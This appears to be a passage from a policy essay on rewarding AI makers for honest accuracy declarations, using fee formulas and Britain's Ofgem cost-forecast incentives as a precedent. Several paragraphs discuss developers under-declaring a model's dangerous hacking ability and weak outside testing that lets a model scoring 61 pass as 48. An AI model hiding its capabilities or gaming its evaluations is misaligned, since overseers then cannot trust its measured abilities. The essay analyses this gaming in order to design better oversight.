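AI authorities don't pay bonuses to companies, but they could vary the fees they charge. Suppose the maker of a triage tool owes €200,000 a quarter for supervision, based on a provisional accuracy of 90%. The authority takes off €30,000 for each percentage point the maker declares above 90%. It takes off another €10,000 for each point the tool scores above the declared figure and adds €50,000 for each point it scores below. If the tool scores 91%, a maker that declared 91% pays €170,000, while one that declared 90% or 92% pays €190,000.

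These fees are too small for the maker in the earlier model, because each declared point also earns it €100,000 in quarterly sales. It would gain €130,000 for an extra declared point and lose only €50,000 if the tool missed it, so it would declare 100%. The authority has to count the sales as part of b. If it sets a at €100,000, b at €200,000 and c at €500,000, the maker's total gain per declared point is €300,000, and its best declaration is 92%. If the authority ignored the sales and set b at €300,000, the maker would declare about 93.3%. The authority would have to estimate the value of a declared point from market data, and the maker would have a strong incentive to mislead it.

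Keeping the old trigger rule would also lower the declared figure. If missing that figure still cost the maker €2 million, the rates that should produce a declaration of 92% would produce one of about 89.3%. The authority would therefore have to define malfunctions by harm or by a measured decline instead of by the declared figure.

The authority could also reward makers with fewer inspections. A maker that had declared its accuracy correctly for two years might face one visit a year instead of four. This would cost the authority nothing, but it should cut only the visits that check paperwork. If it measured the tool less often, it would lose results that the payments depend on. Someone other than the maker must produce those results, because a maker that reported its own could declare 92%, report 92% and collect the full payment for a tool that was 85% accurate.

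Paying developers for declared points would be a bad idea for dangerous abilities, since it would reward them for building models that are better at hacking. The authority could instead charge only for errors, say €3 million for each point by which a declaration is too low and €1 million for each point by which it is too high. By the same reasoning as before, the developer should then declare the 75th percentile of its forecast, which is more likely to be too high than too low. But this assumes a reliable final measurement. If a developer declared 48 and outside testers also got 48 because they didn't try hard enough, the developer would pay nothing, even if the model could really score 61.

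### Honest forecasts in British energy regulation

Weitzman suggested that governments could use the scheme for contracts in which the contractor knows the likely costs better than the government does. Britain tried something similar with its gas and electricity networks. The network companies are mostly local monopolies, so the regulator, Ofgem, decides how much they can charge. It asks them to forecast their costs and sets an allowance. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the difference, which gives it a reason to cut costs but also to exaggerate its forecast. If a company that expects to spend £100 million gets an allowance of £110 million and keeps half of any saving, it makes £5 million without becoming more efficient. Exaggerating costs is a form of underclaiming, because the company says it is less efficient than it expects to be.

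Ofgem responded with the Information Quality Incentive, which let a company keep a smaller share of its savings the further its forecast rose above Ofgem's own estimate of efficient costs. Like the Soviet scheme, it was meant to make an honest forecast pay best.

The scheme didn't produce honest forecasts. Ofgem's *Decision* (2018) on the next round of price controls noted that companies had forecast more than they spent in successive price controls, although more accurate forecasts would have earned them higher rewards. Nearly all the companies wanted to keep the scheme, arguing that specific circumstances had made their costs lower than expected and that Ofgem should have published the details of the rewards before they wrote their plans. Utility Week (2019) reported that energy researchers at the University of Exeter claimed the scheme had let electricity companies "game the system" with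 inflated forecasts, and that SP Energy Networks thought it flawed but better than the proposed replacement.

Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2019) dropped the scheme for gas networks and electricity transmission, mainly because it needed a cost estimate independent of the companies, which Ofgem often didn't have. If the regulator bases its estimate partly on the companies' forecasts, a company that exaggerates its costs also raises the estimate Ofgem judges it against. Ofgem added that the scheme was complex and often misunderstood. Managers can't respond to a reward they don't know how to earn, so an AI authority would do better to publish a few worked examples than to rely on the formula.

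Ofgem replaced the scheme with rules that depend on how much it knows. It planned to let companies keep 50% of any saving where it could set an allowance from independent information, such as past spending or competitive bids, but only 15% for other costs, because an apparent saving there might only reflect an inflated forecast. It also decided to charge companies 10% of any poorly justified costs that it removed from their plans.

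An earlier version of the new rules would have imposed a fixed penalty on a company whose forecast was more than 4% above Ofgem's view, unless Ofgem rated the quality of its plan as good. One company pointed out that a business already above that threshold would pay no more if it inflated its plan much further. The same weakness leads the triage maker to declare 100% when every failure carries the same penalty. Ofgem switched to a penalty that grows with the amount it removes from the plan.

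Ofgem was still using a version of the new incentive when it published its *RIIO 3 Final Determinations overview* (2025). Oxera (2025), an economics consultancy, calculated that six of the eight companies received rewards for their plans. Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending that companies had asked for, compared with 84% in the previous round. The new rules haven't brought the two sides' figures much closer together, though the gap doesn't prove that companies still exaggerate, since Ofgem may be too strict.

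An AI authority could make the same distinction between claims it can check and claims it can't. It can measure a triage tool's accuracy against patients' later diagnoses, so it could attach large payments to the maker's declaration. For a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, it may have little evidence besides the developer's own tests, so large payments would mostly reward developers for making those tests agree with their declarations.
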